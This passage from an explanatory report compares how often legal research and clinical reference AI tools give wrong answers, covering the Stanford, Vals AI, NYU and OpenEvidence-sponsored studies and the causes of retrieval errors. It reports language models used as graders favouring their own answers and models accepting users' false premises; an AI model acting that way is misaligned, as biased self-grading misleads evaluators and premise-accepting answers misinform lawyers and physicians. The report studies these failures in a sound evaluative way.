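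The tools were most accurate on the deliberately misleading questions, which made up only 22 of the 202. The graders were also lenient on them, counting a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. Artificial Lawyer doubted whether such questions were a sound way to test a tool for lawyers, but dropping them would probably have lowered the products' scores.

The broader complaint was that the test did not resemble ordinary use. Thomson Reuters supported it with an internal accuracy figure of about 90%, compared with 42% for the same tool in the Stanford study. Easier questions could explain some of the gap, and so could looser grading, because Magesh and colleagues at Stanford required a valid source as well as a right answer. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed because the company published no questions or grades. The Stanford team released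 half of its questions, with the tools' answers and its own marks, and withheld the rest so that developers could not train on them.

Thomson Reuters also wanted researchers to set benchmarks and definitions in partnership with the industry. Magesh and colleagues are wary of this because, they write, vendor-led audits of facial recognition and hiring software compromised independence and missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness.

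The products also kept changing. The researchers noticed different answers even while they were testing, especially from Lexis+ AI.

### A later test of fifty-state surveys

The most recent independent test of Westlaw and Lexis tools covers one specialized task, the fifty-state survey, which sets out how each state treats the same legal point. Both companies advertise AI features that produce these surveys in minutes. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked such tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. One question was whether a state's law lets officials deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling each year.

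Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys answered 58% of questions correctly, and the survey feature in Lexis+ AI's Protégé assistant answered 64% correctly. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 50%.

Westlaw found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. On the food stamp question it wrongly listed 20 states, often because it misread statutes about deducting child support. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were more often right (69%), but it found only 29% of the laws. A lawyer can correct an overlong list in an afternoon by reading the statutes it cites, but a missing state is harder to catch because the list cites no statute for it.

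The Lexis+ AI answers also depended on how many states the user asked about at once. For 24 questions, the researchers compared a survey of all states with queries covering three states at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% in the full survey to 83% in the three-state queries.

The scores should be treated with care, partly because the researchers were also testing STARA, a tool that some of them had built. STARA first scored 83%. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes, they found 135 laws that the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial products, whose outputs were too long and numerous to check in full. Even if Westlaw had found all 135 laws, its score would have risen by only about 8 points. The Lexis+ AI score might have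 fallen, because its answer would change from right to wrong for every law that both it and the Department had missed.

Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation given with each question. The limit was part of the product, but it meant that the two companies' tools got different input. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and the paper appeared in March 2026, so the tests took place between those dates. They do not cover the version of CoCounsel Legal released in August 2026.

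### The Vals AI reports

In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published its first report comparing legal tools with lawyers. The tools included CoCounsel, Harvey and Vincent AI, a research assistant from vLex. CoCounsel beat the lawyers on all four tasks that Thomson Reuters entered it in, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The study's seven tasks, listed in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), included summarizing documents and building chronologies, but none tested whether a tool could find the right case and describe it correctly.

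Vals AI moved legal research to a separate report, *VLAIR* (2025), published that October. Six large law firms helped supply 200 questions typical of private practice, along with model answers. Vals AI later discarded one question because of a wording mistake. The company put the questions to the tools in the first three weeks of July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

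The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to a press release from Alexi. On sources, the specialist tools averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT.

This result bears on the argument over general-purpose models because the ChatGPT product, unlike GPT-4 in the Stanford test, searched the web by default. It matched the specialist tools on accuracy and did worse only on the authority of its sources. The result doesn't show how it would have compared with Westlaw or Lexis, whose collections are much larger than those of the three startups.

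Evaluators gave each answer 0 to 3 points, so an accuracy score of 80% means an average of 2.4 points. LLRX misreads it as meaning that one answer in five was wrong. The share of imperfect answers could have been anywhere from 20%, if they all scored 0, to 60%, if they all scored 2, the mark for a right conclusion with a minor error or omission. The report therefore gives no hallucination rate comparable to the Stanford figures.

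The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products but lost points for short answers that left out parts of the model answer. They barely discussed the exceptions when asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations, and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%. The lawyers recognized that a California question about a "sponsor" and an unlicensed "broker" referred to a sale of securities, and scored 100%. Some of the AI products took it for a question about real estate.

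Vals AI's research report does not include Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis. Vals AI tests a product only with its vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that vLex withdrew. The published scores therefore come only from vendors that accepted publication, and they may be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

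Thomson Reuters' absence is somewhat inconsistent with its own advice. Its *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* recommends independent side-by-side comparisons to buyers and cites CoCounsel's part in the first Vals report. Vals AI does not seem to have published another legal research round in 2026.

### Trials by librarians and public defenders

People who use the tools at work have run smaller trials. Three law firm librarians put three questions about California and federal law to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI, and presented the results on February 8, 2025. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reports that all three tools gave the right deadline for one type of appeal. They disagreed on whether employees can sue under a California leave law that was then about a year old. Lexis and Westlaw found no right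 to sue, while Vincent found one, partly based on a regulation the others had missed. The librarian who presented that question would not say which answer was correct.

On the third question, about appeals over class actions, every tool stated the legal standard correctly, but Lexis+ AI left out the "death knell" doctrine, under which a party in California must appeal immediately if a court refuses to allow a class action. A lawyer who didn't know this could lose the right to appeal. Under the Stanford scheme, the answer would probably still count as accurate. Three questions are far too few to calculate a rate, but they show how competent tools can disagree on new law.

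Public defenders have reported worse experiences. One interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle. The lawyer gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The answer sounded reasonable, but the case it cited did not support it.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic trial by the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender. Experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, in this case a small set of relevant briefs. Sixty-six percent of its answers had problems. Some contained false citations or misstated the sources, some missed a legal nuance, and others were incomplete, long-winded or off topic.

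The 66% figure includes long-winded answers, which can be entirely true, and the researchers do not say how many answers fell into each group, so it is not a hallucination rate. NotebookLM is also not a legal research product and has no citator. The trial is still evidence that good documents are not enough, since the collection was small and consisted of briefs the office trusted.

The office worked with the researchers to build a search tool that returns paragraphs from the office's past briefs instead of generated answers. A language model only summarizes the briefs to help defenders choose which to open. Of the paragraphs that defenders rated in later rounds of testing, they judged 66% to be relevant. Irrelevant paragraphs are a nuisance, but defenders can recognize them by reading them.

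### What is known about the products on sale

The closest independent evidence for each of the main products is thin, and most of it concerns an earlier version.

| Product | Closest independent test of its research answers | Date of testing |
|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel Legal | Stanford test of Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, an earlier product | May 2024 |
| | Fifty-state survey test of a separate Westlaw tool | 2025 or early 2026 |
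| Lexis+ with Protégé | Stanford test of the first Lexis+ AI | March–April 2024 |
| | Fifty-state survey test of Lexis+ AI | 2025 or early 2026 |
| Vincent AI | Librarians' three questions | By February 2025 |
| Harvey | None known | |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage | Vals AI research report | July 2025 |

A randomized trial with law students also used Vincent AI, but it measured the students' finished work, not the tool's raw answers. The only evidence on Harvey comes from the company's own hallucination benchmark and the first Vals report, which had no legal research task.

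Current products can reasonably be expected to do better than those of 2024, because the underlying models are far stronger and agents can search again when a first search fails, but any improvement would need to be measured. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, describes a test of citation checking in which newer models did not always hallucinate less than older ones. Agents also tend to write longer reports, so a report could contain as many errors as before even if the error rate per statement is lower.

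Vendors' own figures do not establish how often their legal research tools are wrong. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, reported in July that the company's new model, Thomson, performed competitively with the strongest general-purpose models on a range of legal and general benchmarks. That result is for the model alone, while a research product's error rate also depends on its search, its citation checks and the questions lawyers type into it.

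A test that settled how often legal research tools are wrong would have to cover the current products by name, record the mode and date, and include each product even if its vendor disliked the results. It would need both a random sample of lawyers' real questions, supplied by the vendors, and a hard set like Stanford's. Lawyers and a general-purpose model with web search should answer both sets too. Comparing the sets would show how much the choice of questions affects error rates. It would also show how error rates differ between kinds of legal question, which *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes as a substantial source of variation.

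Graders would have to open every source without knowing which product had cited it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether the authority cited for each important claim supports it, given the court, the date and the stage of the case. The results should include the share of statements that are wrong, the share of answers containing at least one wrong statement, and separate counts of refusals and harmful omissions.

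The number of questions also limits how precisely a test can measure an error rate. If a tool made no errors on *n* questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect score on the 202 Stanford questions would therefore be consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, and a vendor would need about 300 flawless answers to support a claim of less than 1%. A test needs around 430 questions per tool to reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

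Such a test is expensive mainly because people have to read the sources. In 2024, LexisNexis's terms of service also prohibited automated queries, so the Stanford team (Magesh and colleagues) had to enter its questions by hand. The team would like professional organizations and other third parties to run these tests, and points to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs a standing test of facial recognition products. Legal research had no equivalent test when they wrote.

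## How often clinical reference tools are wrong

In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared OpenEvidence with leading general-purpose models. Physicians in one study scored OpenEvidence's answers below those of the general-purpose models, while physicians in the other preferred OpenEvidence's. Neither study produced an error rate, because a physician's rating reflects how clear, detailed and well sourced an answer looks as well as whether it is right. Checking the answers against the papers they cite would come closer to measuring one, but researchers have done little of this for the clinical products. They have tested UpToDate Expert AI even less than OpenEvidence.

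### The NYU study

The *Nature Medicine* study by Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone consisted of three tests:

- 500 multiple-choice licensing questions from MedQA
- 500 conversations from HealthBench, a test made by OpenAI in which graders mark a model's reply against a list of criteria
- 100 real queries that NYU physicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT

The clinical tools did worse than the general-purpose models on all three, Palmer reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026). The team submitted the paper in December 2025 and switched to newer general-purpose models during peer review, so the results describe products as they were between late 2025 and spring 2026.

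The real queries are the most informative part because they had never been public, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Twelve American physicians took part, and three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. For this test the team added Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results. The journal's published *Peer Review File* gives the average scores.

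| System | Average score on 100 real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the clinical tools, but the gap was modest. Claude Opus 4.6 led OpenEvidence by 0.28 points on a scale that spans 3 points. Some of that gap came from clarity, on which OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities rated, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which were correctness, completeness and safety.

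The physicians also flagged any answer that contained harmful content or a hallucination. These flags are the study's closest measure of an error rate, and their frequency did not differ significantly between the systems. This is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe, because a test with only 100 questions would usually miss a difference as large as one tool giving harmful advice 2% of the time and another 6%. One of the journal's reviewers also pointed out that the team had not sorted the errors by type or compared the quality of the citations.

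UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of questions in the study. A tool that answers only from one reference work should refuse when that work does not cover the question, but graders who score completeness will still mark it down.

### The study of OpenEvidence users' questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that American physicians had asked OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 2026. One was whether oral fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is contraindicated in pregnancy. A language model lightly reworded each question to remove anything that could identify a patient. The researchers then collected answers from OpenEvidence as it stood on June 15 and from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, the last three with web search on.

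The graders were 149 practicing physicians in 36 states. Each compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without seeing the systems' names, and judged which was better on five qualities. The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost.

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
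| Accuracy | +25% | −2% | −2% | −21% |
| Clinical utility | +30% | +4% | −14% | −19% |
| Source quality | +39% | −3% | −14% | −22% |
| Verifiability | +26% | +1% | −9% | −18% |
| Completeness | +31% | +3% | −4% | −30% |

OpenEvidence's 25-point lead on accuracy comes from graders comparing pairs of answers. Against GPT-5.5, for example, graders found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 more accurate in 15%, and the two about equal in the other 40%. Both answers in a pair may be right, or both wrong, so the lead doesn't show how much more often OpenEvidence was right. When Feng and colleagues counted only the comparisons in which a grader called one answer "much better", the lead shrank to 10 points.

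Graders finished half of the comparisons in 127 seconds or less, which is barely enough time to read two answers and make five judgments, let alone open the sources. Two-thirds of the graders saw the text without its citations, and the figures in the table come from this group. OpenEvidence's largest lead, on source quality, therefore came from physicians who could not see its list of sources and presumably went by the guidelines and trials mentioned in the text. Among graders who did see citations, this lead was larger, at 59 points, but they may have recognized the product from its citation style.

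Physicians who graded the same pair of answers often disagreed. The kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability, which means they agreed on which answer was easier to verify only slightly more than expected by chance. The Stanford study of legal tools had a kappa of 0.77, but the measures are not identical, and people can agree more easily on whether an answer contains an error than on which of two answers they prefer.

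Answer length and graders' familiarity with OpenEvidence do not fully explain its lead. Longer answers generally did better, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which probably accounts for part of its poor showing. But OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 17 points even when its answer was shorter. About half the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognized its style. They favored it by 34 points on accuracy, compared with 23 points among physicians without accounts.

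Who chose to take part is harder to account for. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The two studies differed in almost every part of their design.

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from users of NYU's private GPT | 620, from users of OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
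| Task | Score each answer separately | Choose the better of two answers |
| Qualities scored | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Typed by hand into a browser | Through its API, on the June 15 version |
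| UpToDate Expert AI | Included | Not included |
| OpenEvidence's role | None | Supplied questions, ran the survey, paid graders |

Each team took its real questions from users of one of the competing products, and in each study that kind of product performed best. This may be because people learn what a tool is good at and ask it those things. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to send GPT short questions, while the questions in the other study were far longer. Feng also said the studies may disagree because of how each chose its questions and graded the answers.

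The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also tested 187 questions from HealthBench, which came from neither OpenEvidence's users nor NYU's. OpenEvidence led there too, by 14 points on accuracy, although it had trailed on HealthBench in the NYU study. The two teams used different selections from HealthBench, but the difference in grading is probably more important. Language models graded the NYU answers against fixed criteria, while physicians compared the answers in Feng's study.

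The two studies also scored different qualities, which favored different products. The NYU study scored clarity, on which OpenEvidence did badly, while Feng's team scored source quality, on which it did best. This difference may explain much of the NYU result, but it can't explain why physicians in Feng's study also preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy.

Newer versions of the general-purpose models are unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree, because both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored highest on NYU's real queries, but graders in Feng's study preferred OpenEvidence on every quality. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two tests, but its maker doesn't give version numbers, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

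How researchers accessed the products may also have affected the results. NYU had an API, an interface that lets software send questions and collect answers automatically, for the general-purpose models but not for the clinical tools. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* warned that a browser page can cut answers short or impose a format. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API partly to avoid such problems, but they did little to tailor their prompts to the general-purpose models and say their results are not an upper limit on those models' performance.

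### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence publicly made three technical criticisms of the NYU study, which Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*. The company said that general-purpose models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers, that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style, and that the NYU team had added the real queries only after reviewers complained. In its example of the style problem, OpenEvidence's answer scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header.

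The reviewers had made similar points. In the first version of the paper, an OpenAI model was the only grader on OpenAI's own benchmark, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The *Peer Review File* shows that the NYU team accepted the criticism and replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The team added the real queries at a reviewer's request, which is a normal part of peer review, so OpenEvidence's third point does not count against the result.

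The new panel still consisted of the three general-purpose models under test. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that models grading HealthBench "tend to reward family resemblance". Later research supports part of this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer Feng's 620 questions and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average, and all eight favored their own, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been on NYU's panel. The bias remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria.

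Every general-purpose model had a vote on NYU's panel, and neither clinical tool did. The panel decided by majority, so a model's bias toward its own answers affected only one vote in three. Ansari and colleagues did not include OpenEvidence's answers, so their figures do not show how many HealthBench points the general-purpose models gained from having a vote.

Automated grading does not always put general-purpose models first. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but disagreed with them about the lower places, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. Biased judges may therefore have widened the gap on HealthBench in the NYU study, but they were probably not its only cause.

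OpenEvidence also sent *Nature Medicine* a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology, according to Spichak. It said the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused to give the NYU team access to its API, and cited this to support its conflict-of-interest allegation. The researchers had submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, more than six months before it appeared. That would weaken the allegation if OpenEvidence refused access after the submission, but neither side seems to have said publicly when the refusal came. The journal does not appear to have corrected or retracted the paper.

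The company's part in the rival study is better documented. OpenEvidence approached Feng's group three days after the NYU paper came out, Palmer reported, and the preprint appeared less than two weeks later. The company ran the survey, but none of the authors is affiliated with it. They fixed their statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. One author, Anupam Jena, was also, according to Harvard Medical School, the corresponding author of the *JAMA* usage study that OpenEvidence employees co-wrote.

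These precautions protect the analysis better than the choice of questions and graders, which the company handled. However, Feng's team published all its questions, answers and ratings. The NYU team published its grading rubric and some sample queries but not the full set, so UpToDate's complaint that others could not reproduce the sample is fair.

OpenEvidence has been less consistent about benchmarks. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that tests whose answers are in a model's training data mislead physicians, and that the company rejects "the premise of the entire thing". In September, the company promoted its Darwin model's perfect score on MedQA, which it called "fully-independent", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Kucharski recalls that in 2025 it had also advertised a perfect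 score on the US medical licensing exam. Nadler's objection is sound, but it applies equally to Darwin's score. TechTarget quotes the company as saying that Feng's study is the standard by which people should ultimately judge clinical tools.

### Whether the cited papers support the answers

Neither comparison checked citations against the cited papers, and neither did Lotan and colleagues in their audit of 4,979 OpenEvidence references. The audit does show that OpenEvidence rarely cites papers that don't exist.

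*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer into single statements, fetches the sources the answer cites, and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. Doctors independently checked the language model's judgments. The researchers used SourceCheckup to test seven general-purpose models on 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

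Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search, a general-purpose model, did best. About 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. If the unsupported statements had been spread evenly, almost every answer of ten statements would have contained one, so they must have been concentrated in particular answers. A physician who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has good reason to check the rest.

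An unsupported statement can still be true, so these figures are not rates of wrong medical advice. They also come from models that are well out of date.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind, on a similar scale, for OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. The closest is a small study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which had appeared by June 2026. They asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and examined its answers and its summaries of the sources. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the tool gave wrong dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply.

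The miscarriage answer is a misgrounded answer from a current clinical product. A few chosen questions cannot show how common such answers are, but they do show that the problem occurs in a tool with a very clean record on fabricated citations. *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin library blog, says that research on AI in medicine has largely overlooked inaccurate summaries of sources.

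Clinical reference tools should be tested more on drug questions. About a third of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence concern treatment, but most published evaluations of such tools cover diagnosis and exam questions, according to the French article *OpenEvidence*. Pharmacy Times (2026) searched the medical database PubMed in July for studies of how accurate OpenEvidence's drug information is and found two.

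### Triage and the early evaluations

Researchers have also tested OpenEvidence on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In an earlier benchmark, ChatGPT Health, an assistant for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined whether a tool for physicians fails in the same way, and found that it leans toward caution. Overestimating urgency is better than underestimating it, but a tool that sends too many people to the emergency department wastes beds and money, and frightens patients who could have waited.

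The ChatGPT Health figure is an unreliable benchmark. Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team who objected that the missed emergencies came from only two scenarios, with about 85% from one of them. The test also required the model to choose an answer after a single message. When OpenAI ran the same cases and let the model reply freely, it replied with a request for more information in over 80% of the cases that had looked dangerous. Researchers at Macquarie University made a similar argument. The reassuring result from a structured test of OpenEvidence may also depend on the test's format.

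Early research on OpenEvidence consists mostly of small evaluations. The systematic review that described this evidence as heterogeneous covered 11 of these evaluations, found by January 2026. All of them tested versions older than those now on sale.

In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), physicians reviewed AI tools' answers to 50 clinical questions. They judged 24% of OpenEvidence's answers relevant and based on evidence, compared with 2% to 10% for the general-purpose models of the time. They found that 58% of answers from ChatRWD, a tool that runs new analyses of patient data, met that standard.

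An answer could fail because nobody had published research on the question, so OpenEvidence's score of 24% does not mean that 76% of its answers were false. One reviewer found it most helpful when relevant studies existed. Another called its output "essentially free from hallucinations", unlike that of the general-purpose models. Those models have since gained web search and improved greatly, so the 2024 gap is weak evidence of the current one.

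Vendors' comparisons are less useful for ranking products. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) reports 1,315 comparisons from late 2025 in which physicians put their own questions to Doximity's tool and to a competitor such as OpenEvidence, UpToDate or ChatGPT. The company says physicians favored its product, but in 67% of cases they described the better clinical answer as "nearly the same" as the other or only a "bit better". Doximity expected this because the tools rely on comparable language models. When the answers are that close, a ranking may reflect differences in presentation more than in medical content.

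### The finding that would decide between specialist and general tools

The most useful measure is the share of answers that contain a harmful error, a harmful omission, or an important statement that the cited source does not support. Researchers would need to measure this for both kinds of tool on the same questions, which neither June study did. Preference ratings cannot replace it, because readers may prefer a fluent answer with a wrong dose to a clumsy answer with the right one. The NOHARM study of July 2026 came closer by counting severe errors in clinical cases, and its results favored the clinical tools, but it scored their recommendations without checking whether the cited sources supported their statements.

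The questions should come from both NYU's physicians and OpenEvidence's users. If OpenEvidence made fewer such errors on both sets, the case for a specialist tool would be strong. If a general-purpose model with web search did equally well on the questions from OpenEvidence's users, OpenEvidence's remaining advantages would be things like layout, speed and access to licensed journals. If each kind of tool did better on its own users' questions, physicians would have reason to use both, as Adam Rodman already does.

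The test should also include a general-purpose model that receives the same passages as the specialist tool. Otherwise, a hospital choosing a product could not tell whether a difference came from the collection, the search or the model. Specialists should grade the answers with the sources open. Feng's 620 questions would be enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one, by the same calculation as for legal tools.

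Access is the main obstacle. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would open its API to researchers "case by case", and only if the company could tell them how to test the product properly. He ruled out multiple-choice benchmarks. Wolters Kluwer says it evaluates each request carefully and points to its own validation framework. Researchers can start checking OpenEvidence without permission, because its answers to Feng's questions are public and anyone with access to the journals can compare them with the literature. That study did not include UpToDate Expert AI, so there is no equivalent set of its answers to check.

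## Why retrieval leaves errors in the answer

A curated collection keeps bad documents out of a tool's answers, but the search can still miss the right document, or the model can misread it. Magesh and colleagues tried to find the cause of each hallucinated answer in their 2024 test. All three legal tools listed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare each list with the answer.

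| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, statute or date) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistaken premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

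The columns add up to more than 100% because one error can have several causes. The researchers could not see which excerpts the model had received, so these causes are likely, not proven. The two companies' main tools still seem to have failed differently. Lexis+ AI most often went wrong in the search, while Westlaw's search often found relevant documents from which the model drew the wrong conclusion. A better collection of sources would probably not have prevented most of Westlaw's errors, although vendors argue that good sources make answers reliable.

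### Search finds similar text, not governing law

A passage can match a question closely but have no legal authority. Authority depends on things such as which court wrote the passage and whether a later court overruled it. One question in the Stanford test was about the "moral wrong doctrine", which applies to criminal defendants who misunderstood the facts while doing something immoral. Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar phrase with an unrelated legal meaning.

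A tool can also search for the wrong issue. Given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which a lawyer would have recognized before searching.

Retrieval can also return outdated law. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test from *Casey* even though *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* had overruled that case. An old opinion explaining the test closely matches the text of a question about abortion restrictions, but its wording doesn't show that the test is obsolete. The same tool answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about Tax Court deadlines.

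Medical searches can fail in the same way. Suppose a physician asks how much of a drug to give a patient with failing kidneys. A page on ordinary adult doses may match most of the words in the question and outrank the one paragraph on kidney disease. The model could then quote the page accurately and still recommend too high a dose.

### The model misreads what the search found

Before giving the decision, a court opinion usually describes what each side argued and what the lower court ruled, and a model can mistake any of this for the decision. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in things they created in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game.

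The tool made a related mistake with *Chizmar v. Mackie*, a case about a misdiagnosis. It reported that the Alaska Supreme Court had refused damages for emotional harm without physical injury, but the trial court made that ruling and the Supreme Court reversed it. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California case about a ban on running a grocery store in a building, the tool again reported the opposite of what the appeals court held.

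Westlaw's labels for the majority and the dissent do not prevent this kind of error, because they do not mark where a majority opinion repeats a party's claim or describes the ruling under appeal.

Medical papers have a similar structure. The introduction to a drug trial may explain why earlier researchers expected the drug to work, and the results may show that it did not. A model that takes a sentence from the introduction can cite the trial as evidence that the drug works.

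### When the text and the model's training disagree

A model trained on decades of writing about an old rule may apply that rule even when the retrieved text contradicts it. This may explain why Ask Practical Law AI also applied the undue burden test after *Dobbs*. All three articles it cited discussed the end of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one had "Overturning of Roe" in its title.

A model can also make the opposite error, replacing its own correct answer with a wrong one from the document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both errors using 1,294 questions, each paired with a document containing the answer. Of these questions, 249 concerned drug doses on UpToDate pages. Wu, Wu and Zou altered the answers in the documents and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

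One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The correct figure on the UpToDate page was 30 mg.

| Dose on the page given to GPT-4o | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No page | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o ignored the absurd figure of 300 mg but repeated 45 mg, which is 50% too high but plausible. Across the full results, models adopted false figures more often when the figures were close to the truth and when the models had been less confident in their own answers.

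When models were given a short, clear document, GPT-4o switched from a correct answer of its own to the document's wrong one 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. The opposite error was much rarer, as the six models kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time when only the document was right.

The researchers planted the mistakes and the models date from 2024, so these are not error rates for ordinary use. UpToDate's editors presumably catch most wrong doses. A more realistic danger is a page that is out of date or applies to a different patient. A tool should generally follow the documents it retrieves, but one that does so readily will also repeat their errors.

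### Questions with false premises

A search will usually return the closest documents even if none of them answers the question. This probably explains why Lexis+ AI answered a question about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten with *Luther v. Locke*, which shares a name with the judge. The answer contradicted itself by implying that a Judge Ellis had made the decision, which was actually written by a third judge.

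Ask Practical Law AI made a similar error about *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. It failed to correct a user's mistaken belief about the position of Justice Ginsburg, who had joined the majority, and added more false information about the case.

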